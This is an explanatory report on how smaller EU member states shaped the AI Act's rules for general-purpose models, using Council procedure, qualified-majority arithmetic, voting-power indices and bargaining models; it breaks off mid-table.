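# How smaller EU member states influenced the safety provisions of European AI law

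## What are the AI Act's safety rules, and how do governments negotiate them?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states without needing to be written into national law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The text then needed agreement between the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where national governments amend and adopt laws. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the two reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In 2026 they amended it with a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

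Every EU government has a seat in the Council, from Germany's, which represents more than 80 million people, to Malta's, which represents just over half a million by the Council's count. It is hard to establish how much the smaller states shaped the Act's safety rules, mostly because the bargaining happened in closed meetings.

### A law sorted by risk

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet for faces to add to recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, remain legal, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and documentation. The Omnibus postponed those requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts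 and toys. Systems at the third level mainly face disclosure duties, such as making clear to people that they are talking to a chatbot. The remaining systems face few duties or none.

These rules depend on what a system is for. A model that can write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts has no single purpose to classify, and the Commission's first draft had no separate category for it. The rapid spread of generative AI changed that, according to the legal introduction *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, and the adopted Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. In the debates of 2023, most people called them foundation models.

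### What model providers must do

Article 53 requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The company must hand this over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider is exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform firms that build on the model if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) along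 with information on its architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

These are mostly documentation duties. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties, with no open-source exception. According to the current text of Article 51 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to that class if it has "high impact capabilities", as measured by technical tools and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

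The AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A computer performing 10^18 of these per second would take about 116 days to reach that total. A model below the threshold can still qualify by the other routes. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

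Article 55 then adds four duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures
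- protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it against cyberattack.

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale. According to the European Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers must also notify the Commission that they have such a model. All these obligations have applied since 2 August 2025.

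The Act's safety rules leave many details undecided. Article 55 does not require providers to get permission before releasing a model, and it does not set a level of risk that is too high to accept. How much testing is enough depends on terms like "state of the art" and "adequate", which Article 56 leaves codes of practice to define. Providers can follow these codes to show that they meet their duties. The AI Office organises the drafting and may invite all model providers and national authorities to take part, while independent experts, academics and civil society groups may support the work. A provider that does not follow a code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The AI Office plans to review the code for general-purpose models at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

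The Omnibus did not change Articles 51, 53 and 55, but it rewrote one paragraph of Article 56. Previously, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body with one representative per member state, jointly assessed whether a code of practice covered the legal duties. Under the new wording in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the Commission makes that assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The new paragraph also drops the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The deletion is easy to miss because the *Article 56* page on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu runs the old and new wording together, and Articles 53 and 55 still mention "an approved code of practice".

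### How a draft moves through the Council

A proposal starts in a working party, where experts from all the national governments go through it. The next level up is Coreper, the committee of the governments' ambassadors to the EU, and the ministers are above that. One government, called the presidency, chairs all three levels for six months before the next takes over, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Order of Member States on Presidency* (2019) explains. A small state can do some things that a large state cannot prevent, mostly while it holds the presidency.

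The AI Act went to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. Slovenia, which held the presidency, described the group's work in a progress report of November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Between July and mid-November, Slovenia held eight meetings of the working party, at which the Commission presented the entire text, and five online workshops for experts in the capitals. In October it asked the other governments for written comments and drafting suggestions on the first 29 articles, and eighteen replied. Slovenia wrote the first partial compromise text from those replies and the discussions. A country of about two million people therefore decided, at least for the first round, which suggestions went into the draft that the other governments negotiated from.

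When the experts have settled as much as they can, the presidency takes the file to Coreper, where ambassadors negotiate on instructions from their governments. If the ambassadors settle everything, the text goes to ministers as an "A item", which they adopt without debate unless a government asks to reopen it. About two-thirds of the items on a ministerial agenda are A items, according to the Council of the EU's *Council meetings explained*. Ministers discuss the "B items", which the ambassadors could not settle or found too sensitive to settle themselves. The presidency decides when a file is ready to move up and how much time it gets at each level.

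The ministers' agreement on a text is called a "general approach". It requires a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states in favour and their populations, and it serves as the Council's opening position in negotiations with the Parliament. The two institutions then meet in trilogues, which are closed negotiations that also include the Commission. The presidency represents all 27 governments in these meetings. It needs some room to make concessions, and it must afterwards defend them to the other ambassadors.

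The 2026 amendment shows how the last steps of a negotiation work. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) reported that Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, reached a deal with the Parliament on 7 May and that the ambassadors approved it on 13 May. They also authorised Cyprus to send the Parliament a letter. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) describes how the Council promised in this letter to approve the text if the Parliament adopted it at first reading. The Parliament did so on 16 June, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, when a minister who wanted different wording would have had to undo a finished deal.

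Almost none of the Council presidency's power comes from the EU treaties. Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, traces it to lower-level rules, informal norms and habit. The presidency has power over the schedule, deciding which files get meetings and how many, and over the substance of negotiations. It keeps the single negotiating text, proposes compromises, and decides when to call a vote or declare consensus. It also holds private talks with individual governments, known in Brussels as confessionals, where it learns what each would concede. Häge finds clear evidence that presidencies can use both kinds of power, at least to some extent and under certain conditions.

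Other governments lose little when a presidency gives extra time to a file it favours. They lose something tangible when it tilts the text in its own favour, so they have good reason to fall back on the formal rules to stop it. The presidency is also expected to act as an "honest broker" and set its national interest aside. Ireland, which has held the presidency since July 2026, describes its job in those words on the website of the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU.

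### Rules that the Commission adopts later

Some decisions about frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, come after the law is passed. These decisions take two forms, which give governments different powers to check the Commission.

The Commission adopts a *delegated act* on its own. The Council or the Parliament then has three months to object, which either can extend by another three, and either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The Commission uses this procedure to change the 10^25 threshold. An *implementing act* goes first to a committee in which member states vote on the draft. The Commission would use this form if it judged a code of practice inadequate and wanted to impose common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55. A government can therefore oppose a draft implementing act in committee before the Commission adopts it, but has to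 assemble a majority to veto a delegated act after adoption.

### Which states are small, and when they held the chair

A "smaller member state" here means any of the 22 EU members outside the five most populous (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland). Those five hold about two-thirds of the EU's population.

Any such line is arbitrary. This one falls at a real gap, since Poland has nearly twice as many people as Romania, the next largest country. But it groups Romania and the Netherlands, with about 19 and 18 million people, with Malta, and it makes sense to treat the first two as mid-sized. Population is also only one measure. It counts in Council votes, but it matters much less for whether a ministry has a few people who understand model evaluations or whether a country has AI companies to protect. Ranking countries by either of those would produce a different order.

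The table shows who chaired the Council from the proposal of the Act to the end of 2026. Most dates come from the Council. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) gives the dates of the Parliament's votes and of Coreper's approval in 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) gives the date of the Omnibus proposal.

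| Half-year | Presidency | Smaller state? | Stage of the file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021, first | Portugal | Yes | Commission proposes the Act (21 April); working party starts |
| 2021, second | Slovenia | Yes | First partial compromise text (November) |
| 2022, first | France | No | Drafting continues in the working party |
| 2022, second | Czechia | Yes | General approach (6 December) |
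| 2023, first | Sweden | Yes | Parliament adopts its position (14 June), opening the way to trilogues |
| 2023, second | Spain | No | Trilogues; political agreement (9 December) |
| 2024, first | Belgium | Yes | Coreper approves the final text (2 February); Parliament votes (13 March); Council adopts (21 May) |
| 2024, second | Hungary | Yes | Act enters into force (1 August) |
| 2025, first | Poland | No | First bans apply (2 February); legal deadline for codes of practice (2 May) |
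| 2025, second | Denmark | Yes | Duties for general-purpose models apply (2 August); Commission proposes the Omnibus (19 November) |
| 2026, first | Cyprus | Yes | Council position (13 March), deal with Parliament (7 May) and adoption (29 June) of the Omnibus |
| 2026, second | Ireland | Yes | Omnibus signed (8 July) and in force (27 July) |

Smaller states held nine of the twelve presidencies. That is about what rotation would produce, since 22 of the 27 members are smaller states and each member takes a turn every thirteen and a half years. Governments had fixed the order before the Commission proposed the Act, so Czechia brokered the general approach because its turn had come, not because of its views on AI. The main exception among the larger states was Spain, which led the trilogues that settled the rules for general-purpose models.

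### Which documents survive

The public mostly sees only the end of the Council's work. The Council streams ministers' sessions when they debate or vote on a law, and it publishes the votes. It has also published its general approach on the AI Act, and working party agendas are often available. For example, the Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026) for a telecommunications meeting on 16 April 2026 lists a paper numbered WK 4034/26. "WK" marks a working paper, the usual form for governments' written comments, and the Council does not routinely publish working papers.

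Anyone can still request a document under the EU's access rules. Schmalenberger, a German lawyer, used them to obtain slides shown to the telecommunications working party (*Presentations held during 23 September 2025 meeting of the Working Party*). The Austrian parliament's public database also holds Council papers, including the Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2024) for a February 2024 meeting.

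Even documents that become public may not show which government held which position. Slovenia's progress report is marked LIMITE, which restricts circulation, but it is now on the Council's website. In it, Slovenia attributed opinions to "many delegations" or "several Member States" and never to a named government.

Leaks fill part of the gap. Governments circulate informal position papers, called non-papers, and journalists sometimes obtain these or the presidency's drafts. A leaked non-paper is good evidence of what a government asked for at the time. A press account of what an ambassador said in Coreper is weaker evidence, because it usually relies on unnamed diplomats who had their own reasons to talk.

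The confessionals have no public record, and Coreper and the trilogues have no public transcript. The surviving evidence is therefore skewed towards governments that published their views or had them leaked. A government with no recorded position may have had no opinion on foundation models, or it may have told the presidency privately what it would not accept.

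## How much voting power does a smaller state have in the Council?

When a government privately tells the presidency that it cannot accept a clause, the presidency has to judge whether that government could block the law. A government's power to do so depends on the Council's voting rules and on how many other governments object.

Under the main rule, in Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union, a law needs the votes of at least 55% of the Council's members, and of at least fifteen of them. These two conditions are currently equivalent, since 55% of 27 members is 14.85. The states in favour must also represent at least 65% of the EU's population. However, a blocking minority must include at least four members, so if only three states withhold their votes, the law passes, however many people they represent. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers*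 explains that this last rule is there to stop a very small number of populous states from blocking a decision.

Under Article 238(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a qualified majority requires 72% of the states when a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief. The Commission proposed both the AI Act and the Omnibus, so the ordinary thresholds applied.

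The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* explains that abstaining has the same effect as voting against. This is because the thresholds are shares of all member states and of the whole EU population, not just of those voting. A government that abstains because its ministries disagree therefore still helps the law's opponents.

States can therefore block a law in two ways. Thirteen states of any size can do it, because only fourteen are then left to vote in favour. A smaller group needs at least four states that together have more than 35% of the EU's population.

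### The arithmetic of November 2023

The Council updates its population figures every year. The shares in this table come from *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022), which set the figures for 2023.

| States | Sum of population shares (%) | Total | Can they block a law? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, France, Italy | 18.59 + 15.16 + 13.32 | 47.07% | No, there are only three |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 47.07 + 0.12 | 47.19% | Yes |
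| The 24 states other than Germany, France and Italy | 100 − 47.07 | 52.93% | Yes, and they can also pass one |
| The five most populous states | 47.07 + 10.60 (Spain) + 8.41 (Poland) | 66.08% | Yes |
| The 22 smaller states | 100 − 66.08 | 33.92% | Only by number |
| The 13 least populous states | 0.12 + 0.14 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.42 + 0.47 + 0.63 + 0.86 + 1.13 + 1.21 + 1.24 + 1.31 + 1.53 | 9.56% | Only by number |

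On 18 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models, according to Agence Europe's press report *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The three had 47% of the EU's population, more than enough for a blocking minority, but they also needed a fourth state. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* was therefore wrong to say that the three could form one. If the Council had voted and all the other governments had supported binding rules, those 24 states would have outvoted the three.

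The 24 states were far below the 65% population threshold and could have won only because fewer than four states opposed them. Any one of the 24 could therefore have blocked the majority by voting against or abstaining, and Malta, with 0.12% of the population, had as much power to do this as Spain.

This gave the smaller states an unusual kind of leverage. France, Germany and Italy needed one partner and had 24 candidates, so they could easily replace a government that demanded a lot in return for joining them. Spain, which held the presidency, would have needed all 24 to override the three. Each of the 22 smaller states could therefore have threatened to leave the majority, almost as if the 24 had to decide unanimously. They had more leverage with the presidency than with the three large states, provided that the presidency was seriously considering a vote.

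The same arithmetic came up again before the ambassadors voted on the final text on 2 February 2024. According to a news report republished in OODA Loop's *EU countries strike deal on landmark AI rulebook*, Germany, France and Austria had hinted that they might oppose it, and Italy had not disclosed its intentions. On the 2023 figures, Germany, France and Austria had 35.75% of the population (18.59 + 15.16 + 2.00), which was just enough to block the text, but they were one state short. Italy would have made it four states and 49.07%. On 30 January, Germany's digital minister indicated that Berlin would support the deal, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. That left France, Italy and Austria with only 30.48% (15.16 + 13.32 + 2.00). They would have needed more than 4.5 percentage points from elsewhere, and no single smaller state has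 that many people, not even Romania (4.25%). A small fourth state can complete a block only if the large states already have enough of the population, which in practice usually means that Germany has to be among them.

A real case of this kind arose over a different law, the Platform Work Directive, which covers the employment status of people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. In February 2024 France, Germany, Greece and Estonia withheld their support. Cazenave (2024), in *EU countries adopt platform work directive*, describes Greece and Estonia as having abstained. On the 2023 figures the four had 36.42% of the EU population (15.16 + 18.59 + 2.37 + 0.30), enough to block the text. Estonia's 0.30% made no difference to the population test, but if either Estonia or Greece had voted in favour, only three states would have remained, too few to block. On 11 March both voted in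 favour, and the directive passed over French and German opposition, as DW's *EU states agree to regulate Deliveroo, Uber workers' rights* (2024) reported.

### Can the smaller states block a law by themselves?

They cannot do so by population. In 2023, all 22 together had 33.92% of the EU's population, about 4.8 million people short of the threshold. The gap has narrowed only slightly since then, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the same 22 states at 34.02% for 2026.

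On paper, smaller states can block a law much more easily by number than by population. The thirteen least populous states, from Malta up to Bulgaria, have less than a tenth of the EU's people but together can stop any law that needs a qualified majority. In practice, it is hard to get thirteen governments to object to the same thing strongly enough to vote against it.

The five largest states and the 22 smaller ones need each other to pass a law. The five largest meet the population threshold with 66.08%, but they need ten smaller states to reach the required fifteen. The 22 smaller states need two of the large ones, and any two are enough, because 24 states in favour leave only three against, too few to block a law. The majority available in November 2023 consisted of the 22 smaller states plus Spain and Poland.

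A group of states too small to block a decision can still ask for more time. EU Monitor's *European Council decides by qualified majority* describes this mechanism for the European Council, where heads of government meet, and a similar one exists for ministers. Opponents can use it if they have 55% of the population share or number of states needed to block, which is 19.25% of the population (0.55 × 35) or eight states (0.55 × 13 = 7.15, rounded up). France, Germany and Italy could therefore have asked to continue the talks even without a fourth partner.

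### When one government is enough

Under Article 293(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the Council must normally act unanimously, rather than by qualified majority, to amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes. A guide from CVCE, an archive on European integration, described the same rule under the earlier treaties. The main exception for ordinary laws applies when the Council and the Parliament have failed to agree after two readings and a conciliation committee is looking for a compromise.

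In practice the Commission usually avoids this situation. It can change its proposal at any time before the Council acts. When it accepts a compromise, the compromise counts as the Commission's text, and a qualified majority in the Council is enough to adopt it. This is one reason the Commission's presence in the trilogues matters, even though it has no vote in the Parliament or the Council.

Adding a category for general-purpose models meant amending the Commission's 2021 draft. With the Commission's support, this needed a qualified majority. Had the Commission opposed it, any government could have blocked the addition at that stage, and Malta's vote would have counted as much as Germany's. This rule protects the Commission's text more than it protects small states, because a government that wants stricter rules than the Commission will accept needs every other government to agree.

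### Putting a number on voting power

The Banzhaf index is one of the two most common measures of how often a state's vote would decide the result, which its share of the population does not show. It is calculated from all the coalitions that have enough votes to pass a law. A state is "critical" in a coalition if the law would fail without its vote. The state's score is the number of coalitions in which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all states, so the scores add up to 100%.

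Take an invented council with four members. A has 40% of the population, B has 30%, C has 20% and D has 10%. A law needs three states and 65% of the population. Only four coalitions can pass one:

| Coalition | Population | Critical members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 90% | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 80% | A, B, D |
| A, C, D | 70% | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100% | A |

B, C and D together have three states but only 60% of the population, so they cannot pass a law. A is critical four times and each of the others twice, ten times in total, so A's index is 40% and the others have 20% each. B has three times as many people as D but no more power, because A can pass a law with any two of the others.

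Another version does not force the results to add up to 100%. It divides each state's count by the number of ways the other states could vote, which is 2^(n−1) for a council of n members, or eight here. If every combination of votes were equally likely, A would decide the result in four cases out of eight and D in two.

A small state can also have a vote but no voting power, as Luxembourg did from 1958 to 1973 in the Council of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other states' votes added up to exactly 11, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes, so its voting power index was zero.

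Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, calculated the indices for all 27 current members. They used Eurostat's 2023 populations, which differ slightly from the Council's. This is a selection:

| State | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Share of EU population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 12.21% | 18.14% | 18.81% |
| France | 10.08% | 13.60% | 15.18% |
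| Italy | 8.77% | 11.48% | 13.12% |
| Spain | 7.69% | 9.27% | 10.72% |
| Poland | 6.21% | 6.64% | 8.20% |
| Netherlands (mid-sized) | 3.79% | 3.60% | 3.97% |
| Czechia | 2.97% | 2.47% | 2.41% |
| Denmark | 2.39% | 1.70% | 1.32% |
| Slovenia | 1.93% | 1.08% | 0.47% |
| Malta | 1.74% | 0.83% | 0.12% |

The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each state would be the one that makes a coalition large enough to win if states joined one at a time, in random order. In the invented council, A would have 50% and each of the others 16.7%.

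On either index, most smaller states have a larger share of voting power than of population. Germany's population is about 157 times Malta's, but its Banzhaf index is only 7 times Malta's and its Shapley–Shubik index 22 times. The exceptions are the two mid-sized states, Romania and the Netherlands, whose share of voting power is slightly below their share of population.

However, the choice of index matters a lot. Together, the 22 smaller states have 55% of the power on the Banzhaf index but 41% on the Shapley–Shubik index. Kovács and colleagues calculated that if France and Germany always voted together, their combined Shapley–Shubik index would rise from 31.7% to 41.1%, while their combined Banzhaf index would fall from 22.3% to 18.4%. If Denmark, Sweden, Finland and the three Baltic states voted as one, they would be the most powerful player in the Council on the Banzhaf index, but would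 rank behind Germany, France and Italy on the Shapley–Shubik index.

This disagreement comes from different assumptions about how governments behave. Petróczy and Csató (2023) explain in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* that the Banzhaf index assumes each government decides independently, as if by tossing a coin, while the Shapley–Shubik index assumes some proposals appeal to everybody and others to nobody. They prefer the second because a proposal that some governments like is more likely to attract the rest. That seems right, but neither index accounts for which governments agree on AI or which care about it.

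The indices also leave out the four-state requirement, the rule that mattered most in November 2023. Petróczy and Csató ignore it, as most researchers do, because it overrides only 21 potential blocks out of more than 67 million. On the 2023 figures, those 21 include Germany with France and Italy, and Germany with France and Austria. Leaving them out is harmless for an average over every possible vote, but for the AI Act it removes the cases in which a small fourth state had the most leverage.

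### Why governments rarely vote each other down

Petróczy and Csató calculate that only 13.2% of all possible coalitions could pass a law, so if each government tossed a coin to decide its vote, the Council would reject about seven proposals in eight. In practice, governments oppose proposals far less often. *The State of Consensus in the EU* (2024), by the Berlin research institute SWP, covers more than 1,300 public votes between the end of 2009 and September 2023. No government voted against in almost 83% of them, and every government voted in favour in 64%. SWP also found that the majority very rarely overrides four or more states, even when it has enough votes to do so.

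Governments in the Council still have a strong habit of agreement, but unanimous decisions have become less common. EUmatrix's *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels* reports that governments adopted over 70% of decisions unanimously between 2020 and 2022, but fewer than 60% by March 2025. EUmatrix's later *EU Council* (2026) finds that a small group of governments, above all Hungary's, accounts for much of the dissent.

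Some large states benefit from this habit more than others. Other states outvoted France only five times in SWP's data. Germany was in the minority almost as often as Poland or Hungary, and Brussels officials call an abstention a "German vote". Wimmel, in *„The German Vote“ im Rat der Europäischen Union*, judges Germany's record surprisingly poor, given its means of avoiding such defeats. But SWP notes that the Council had never outvoted France and Germany together in a public vote until the Platform Work Directive in March 2024. A vote of 24 against France, Germany and Italy in November 2023 would have been lawful but unprecedented. A presidency considering such a vote had to weigh how the three would behave on every other file and the risk that one of the 24 would back out.

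A high rate of consensus is also hard to interpret. Governments may change a text until the small states can accept it, or, equally, a government that knows it will lose may give up and vote in favour. The voting records cannot show which happened. Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues note in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor* that the Council publishes votes on laws but not on its negotiating positions, so their data covers governments' reactions to a final compromise but little of the argument before it.

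The votes on the AI Act, for example, don't show the opposition that preceded them. The German economy ministry (BMWK, 2024) announced that the ambassadors had approved the Act unanimously on 2 February 2024. Ministers held the formal vote on 21 May (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2024), and Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) reported that all 27 voted in favour. But Bertuzzi (2024), reporting for Euractiv, described a French effort behind the scenes to gather enough opposition to win concessions or even reject the deal. The effort failed once Germany decided to support the text, and France never had to cast a losing vote because every ambassador could work out the result beforehand.

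## What does research say about when smaller states get their way?

Political scientists find out who won an argument in the Council by asking the people who took part. The largest collection of their answers is the Decision-making in the European Union (DEU) dataset. Its third version, which Arregui and Perarnaud (2021) describe in *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union*, covers 141 proposed laws and 363 disputed issues from 1999 to 2019. Of those proposals, 69 date from when the EU had 15 members, 56 from after the enlargements of 2004 and 2007, and only 16 from 2016 to 2019.

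This evidence suggests that smaller states do at least as well as large ones in ordinary lawmaking. But the most detailed studies all examine the same negotiations, from around 1999 to 2001, and they show who was satisfied with a law more reliably than who shaped it.

### How researchers score a negotiation

The interviewees are politicians, diplomats and civil servants who worked on the law. For each disputed issue, they identify the two most extreme positions that anyone advocated, which become 0 and 100 on a scale. They then place each government, the Commission, the Parliament and the final outcome on that scale. They also rate from 0 to 100 how much each government cared about the issue, which is called its salience. A salience score of 50 describes a government that would use arguments, but not its power, to change the result (Warntjen 2008, *The Council Presidency*).

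Bargaining success is how close the final law comes to what a government wanted, whether or not that government caused the result. The simplest measure is the distance between the government's position and the outcome. However, this treats a defeat on a trivial point as equal to a defeat on a vital one. Golub (2012), in *How the European Union does not work*, therefore multiplies the distance by salience, and illustrates the difference with a dispute over honey. Some governments wanted no label of origin (0), while others wanted a label naming the region (100). The outcome was 80: a country label for honey from outside the EU, with special rules for blends. These are five of the fifteen governments:

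| State | Position | Salience | Distance from outcome | Distance × salience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ireland | 40 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Germany | 20 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Portugal | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |

Portugal did much better than Germany on distance alone, but Germany did better once salience was included, because it hardly cared about honey labels. Including salience is reasonable when measuring satisfaction, but it oddly implies that a government that cares about nothing can never lose.

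The scores have other weaknesses. They rest on interviewees' judgements, and Bicchi and Arregui (2025), in *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU*, count 494 interviews behind the DEU data. The DEU researchers checked the answers against each other and against official documents, but nobody can calculate a margin of error for a judgement. Warntjen objects to averaging distances across issues. In one education law, the distance from 0 to 100 was the difference between no funding and €2.5 billion on one issue, and between the phrases "European Dimension of Education" and "European Education Area" on another. Warntjen compares averaging the two to averaging a company's profits in several currencies without converting them.

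### Two ways to predict a compromise

To judge whether a government did well, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened anyway. One common estimate is the compromise model, which predicts that the outcome will be the average of all positions, weighted by each government's power and salience:

outcome = Σ(s × v × p) ÷ Σ(s × v)

Here *s* is a government's salience, *v* its voting power and *p* its position, and Σ means adding up over all governments.

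This illustration uses real population shares for 2023 but invented positions and saliences. A position of 0 means a voluntary code of conduct for foundation models, which is close to what France, Germany and Italy requested in November 2023, according to Agence Europe. A position of 100 means binding duties for every such model.

| Group | Position | Salience | Number of states | Share of population (%) |
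| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, Germany, Italy | 10 | 80 | 3 | 47.07 |
| Spain, Poland | 70 | 60 | 2 | 19.01 |
| The 22 smaller states | 80 | 40 | 22 | 33.92 |

If every state has equal weight, the predicted outcome is

(3×80×10 + 2×60×70 + 22×40×80) ÷ (3×80 + 2×60 + 22×40) = 81,200 ÷ 1,240 ≈ 65.

If population determines the weights, it is

(47.07×80×10 + 19.01×60×70 + 33.92×40×80) ÷ (47.07×80 + 19.01×60 + 33.92×40) = 226,042 ÷ 6,263 ≈ 36.

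So the same preferences produce fairly strict rules or fairly weak ones, depending on how much population counts. DEU researchers usually measure power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which gives a prediction of about 38 here. The prediction also depends on salience, or how much each state cares about the issue. If the 22 smaller states cared as much as the three large ones, the population-weighted prediction would rise from 36 to 44.

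In the compromise model, governments want an agreement and meet somewhere in the middle. Warntjen also uses a pivot model, in which they bargain hard. The pivot is the government least eager for change whose vote is still needed to pass the law. It can hold out for exactly what it wants because the others prefer that to no change.

If no deal means no rules at all, which is 0 on the scale, the pivot model predicts 70. The 24 states at 70 or above can pass a law without the other three, and Spain and Poland, at 70, are the least eager of the 24. If Malta moves from 80 to 10, four states can block the law, so at least one of them has to agree to it and the prediction falls to 10. In the compromise model with population weights, the same move changes the outcome by about 0.05 points.

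A very small state therefore has either almost no influence or a great deal, depending on how governments bargain. Golub reports that models that give the status quo an important role, such as the pivot model, have predicted outcomes in the DEU data significantly less well than models that do not. This fits the Council's habit of agreement and suggests that small states rarely exploit their position as fully as they could. But the finding is an average over many laws, most of them less contentious than the rules on foundation models. Warntjen considers it an open question which kind of bargaining is more typical and tests both models.

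### Do large states win more often?

Golub compared the four largest members of the 15-member EU (Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom) with each of the other eleven on 162 disputed issues. The large state did not do significantly better in any of the 44 pairs, and the smaller state did significantly better in seven: Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Ireland beat France; Finland and Sweden beat Italy; and Finland beat Germany.

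The largest gap was between France and Finland, at 893 points of salience-weighted distance. Average salience was 58 when a government took a position, so the gap corresponds to roughly 15 points on the 100-point scale.

Golub also ran the comparison with estimates filled in for governments that had taken no position, and the number of pairs that smaller states won rose from seven to fourteen. The second figure deserves less weight because the estimates mostly add small losses for small states. Small states take positions on fewer issues than large states do, and salience averaged only 11 in the cases without a position, so a government's loss there is small almost regardless of the outcome.

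Earlier studies of the same data found that states win about equally. According to Golub, a 2011 book by Robert Thomson, one of the project's leaders, found only one pair of states with unequal success, in which Sweden did better than France. The political scientist Stefanie Bailer found two such pairs, with Sweden and Finland each doing better than France. Bailer (2004) also concluded that votes and economic strength bring success only under some conditions.

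Golub and the earlier studies disagree for two reasons. The earlier studies did not weight losses by salience. They also compared each state's average and treated two states as equal if the margins of error overlapped, while Golub compared states issue by issue. If one government is always ten points closer to the outcome than its neighbour, but both governments' distances vary widely from issue to issue, their averages may look indistinguishable even though the first does better every time. Golub is right to compare issue by issue. Whether to weight by salience depends on whether the question is about satisfaction or influence.

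None of these studies shows large states consistently beating small ones, but Golub's results do not show that being small is an advantage either. Belgium, Greece, Portugal and the Netherlands beat no large state in the main comparison, and neither did Spain, which Golub counts among the smaller states. The United Kingdom did not lose to any state. Another study Golub cites, by Torsten Selck and Michael Kaeding, found that Germany and the United Kingdom did better than France and Italy.

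Golub also warns that the data cover only a limited period. Small states may have been receiving concessions in return for earlier ones of their own, or they may have done worse since. And Slovenia, Czechia, Hungary and Cyprus, which all chaired the Council at some stage of the AI Act or its amendment, joined the EU only in 2004.

### What helps a small state

Large states have bigger administrations and economies, and a small ministry cannot follow every file. In the 94 issues that Warntjen analysed, interviewees could give the positions of France, Germany and Italy on every issue, but not Luxembourg's on ten issues or Austria's on nine. Concentrating on a few issues may help. Golub finds that governments with positions on fewer issues have smaller losses, but admits that this is partly because they have less to lose.

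Golub also estimated how much other factors matter. The table shows the results for issues that the Council could decide by qualified majority, which was also the rule for the AI Act. The last column gives these results in points on the 100-point scale for an issue of average salience. Positive numbers mean the outcome is further from what the government wanted.

| Factor | Change in weighted loss | Approximate points on the scale |
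| --- | --- | --- |
| Position 10 points more extreme | +431 | +7 |
| One more point of "network capital" | −290 | −5 |
| Holding the presidency when the Council agrees | −425 | −7 |
| Being France | +735 | +13 |
| Being Germany | +368 | +6 |

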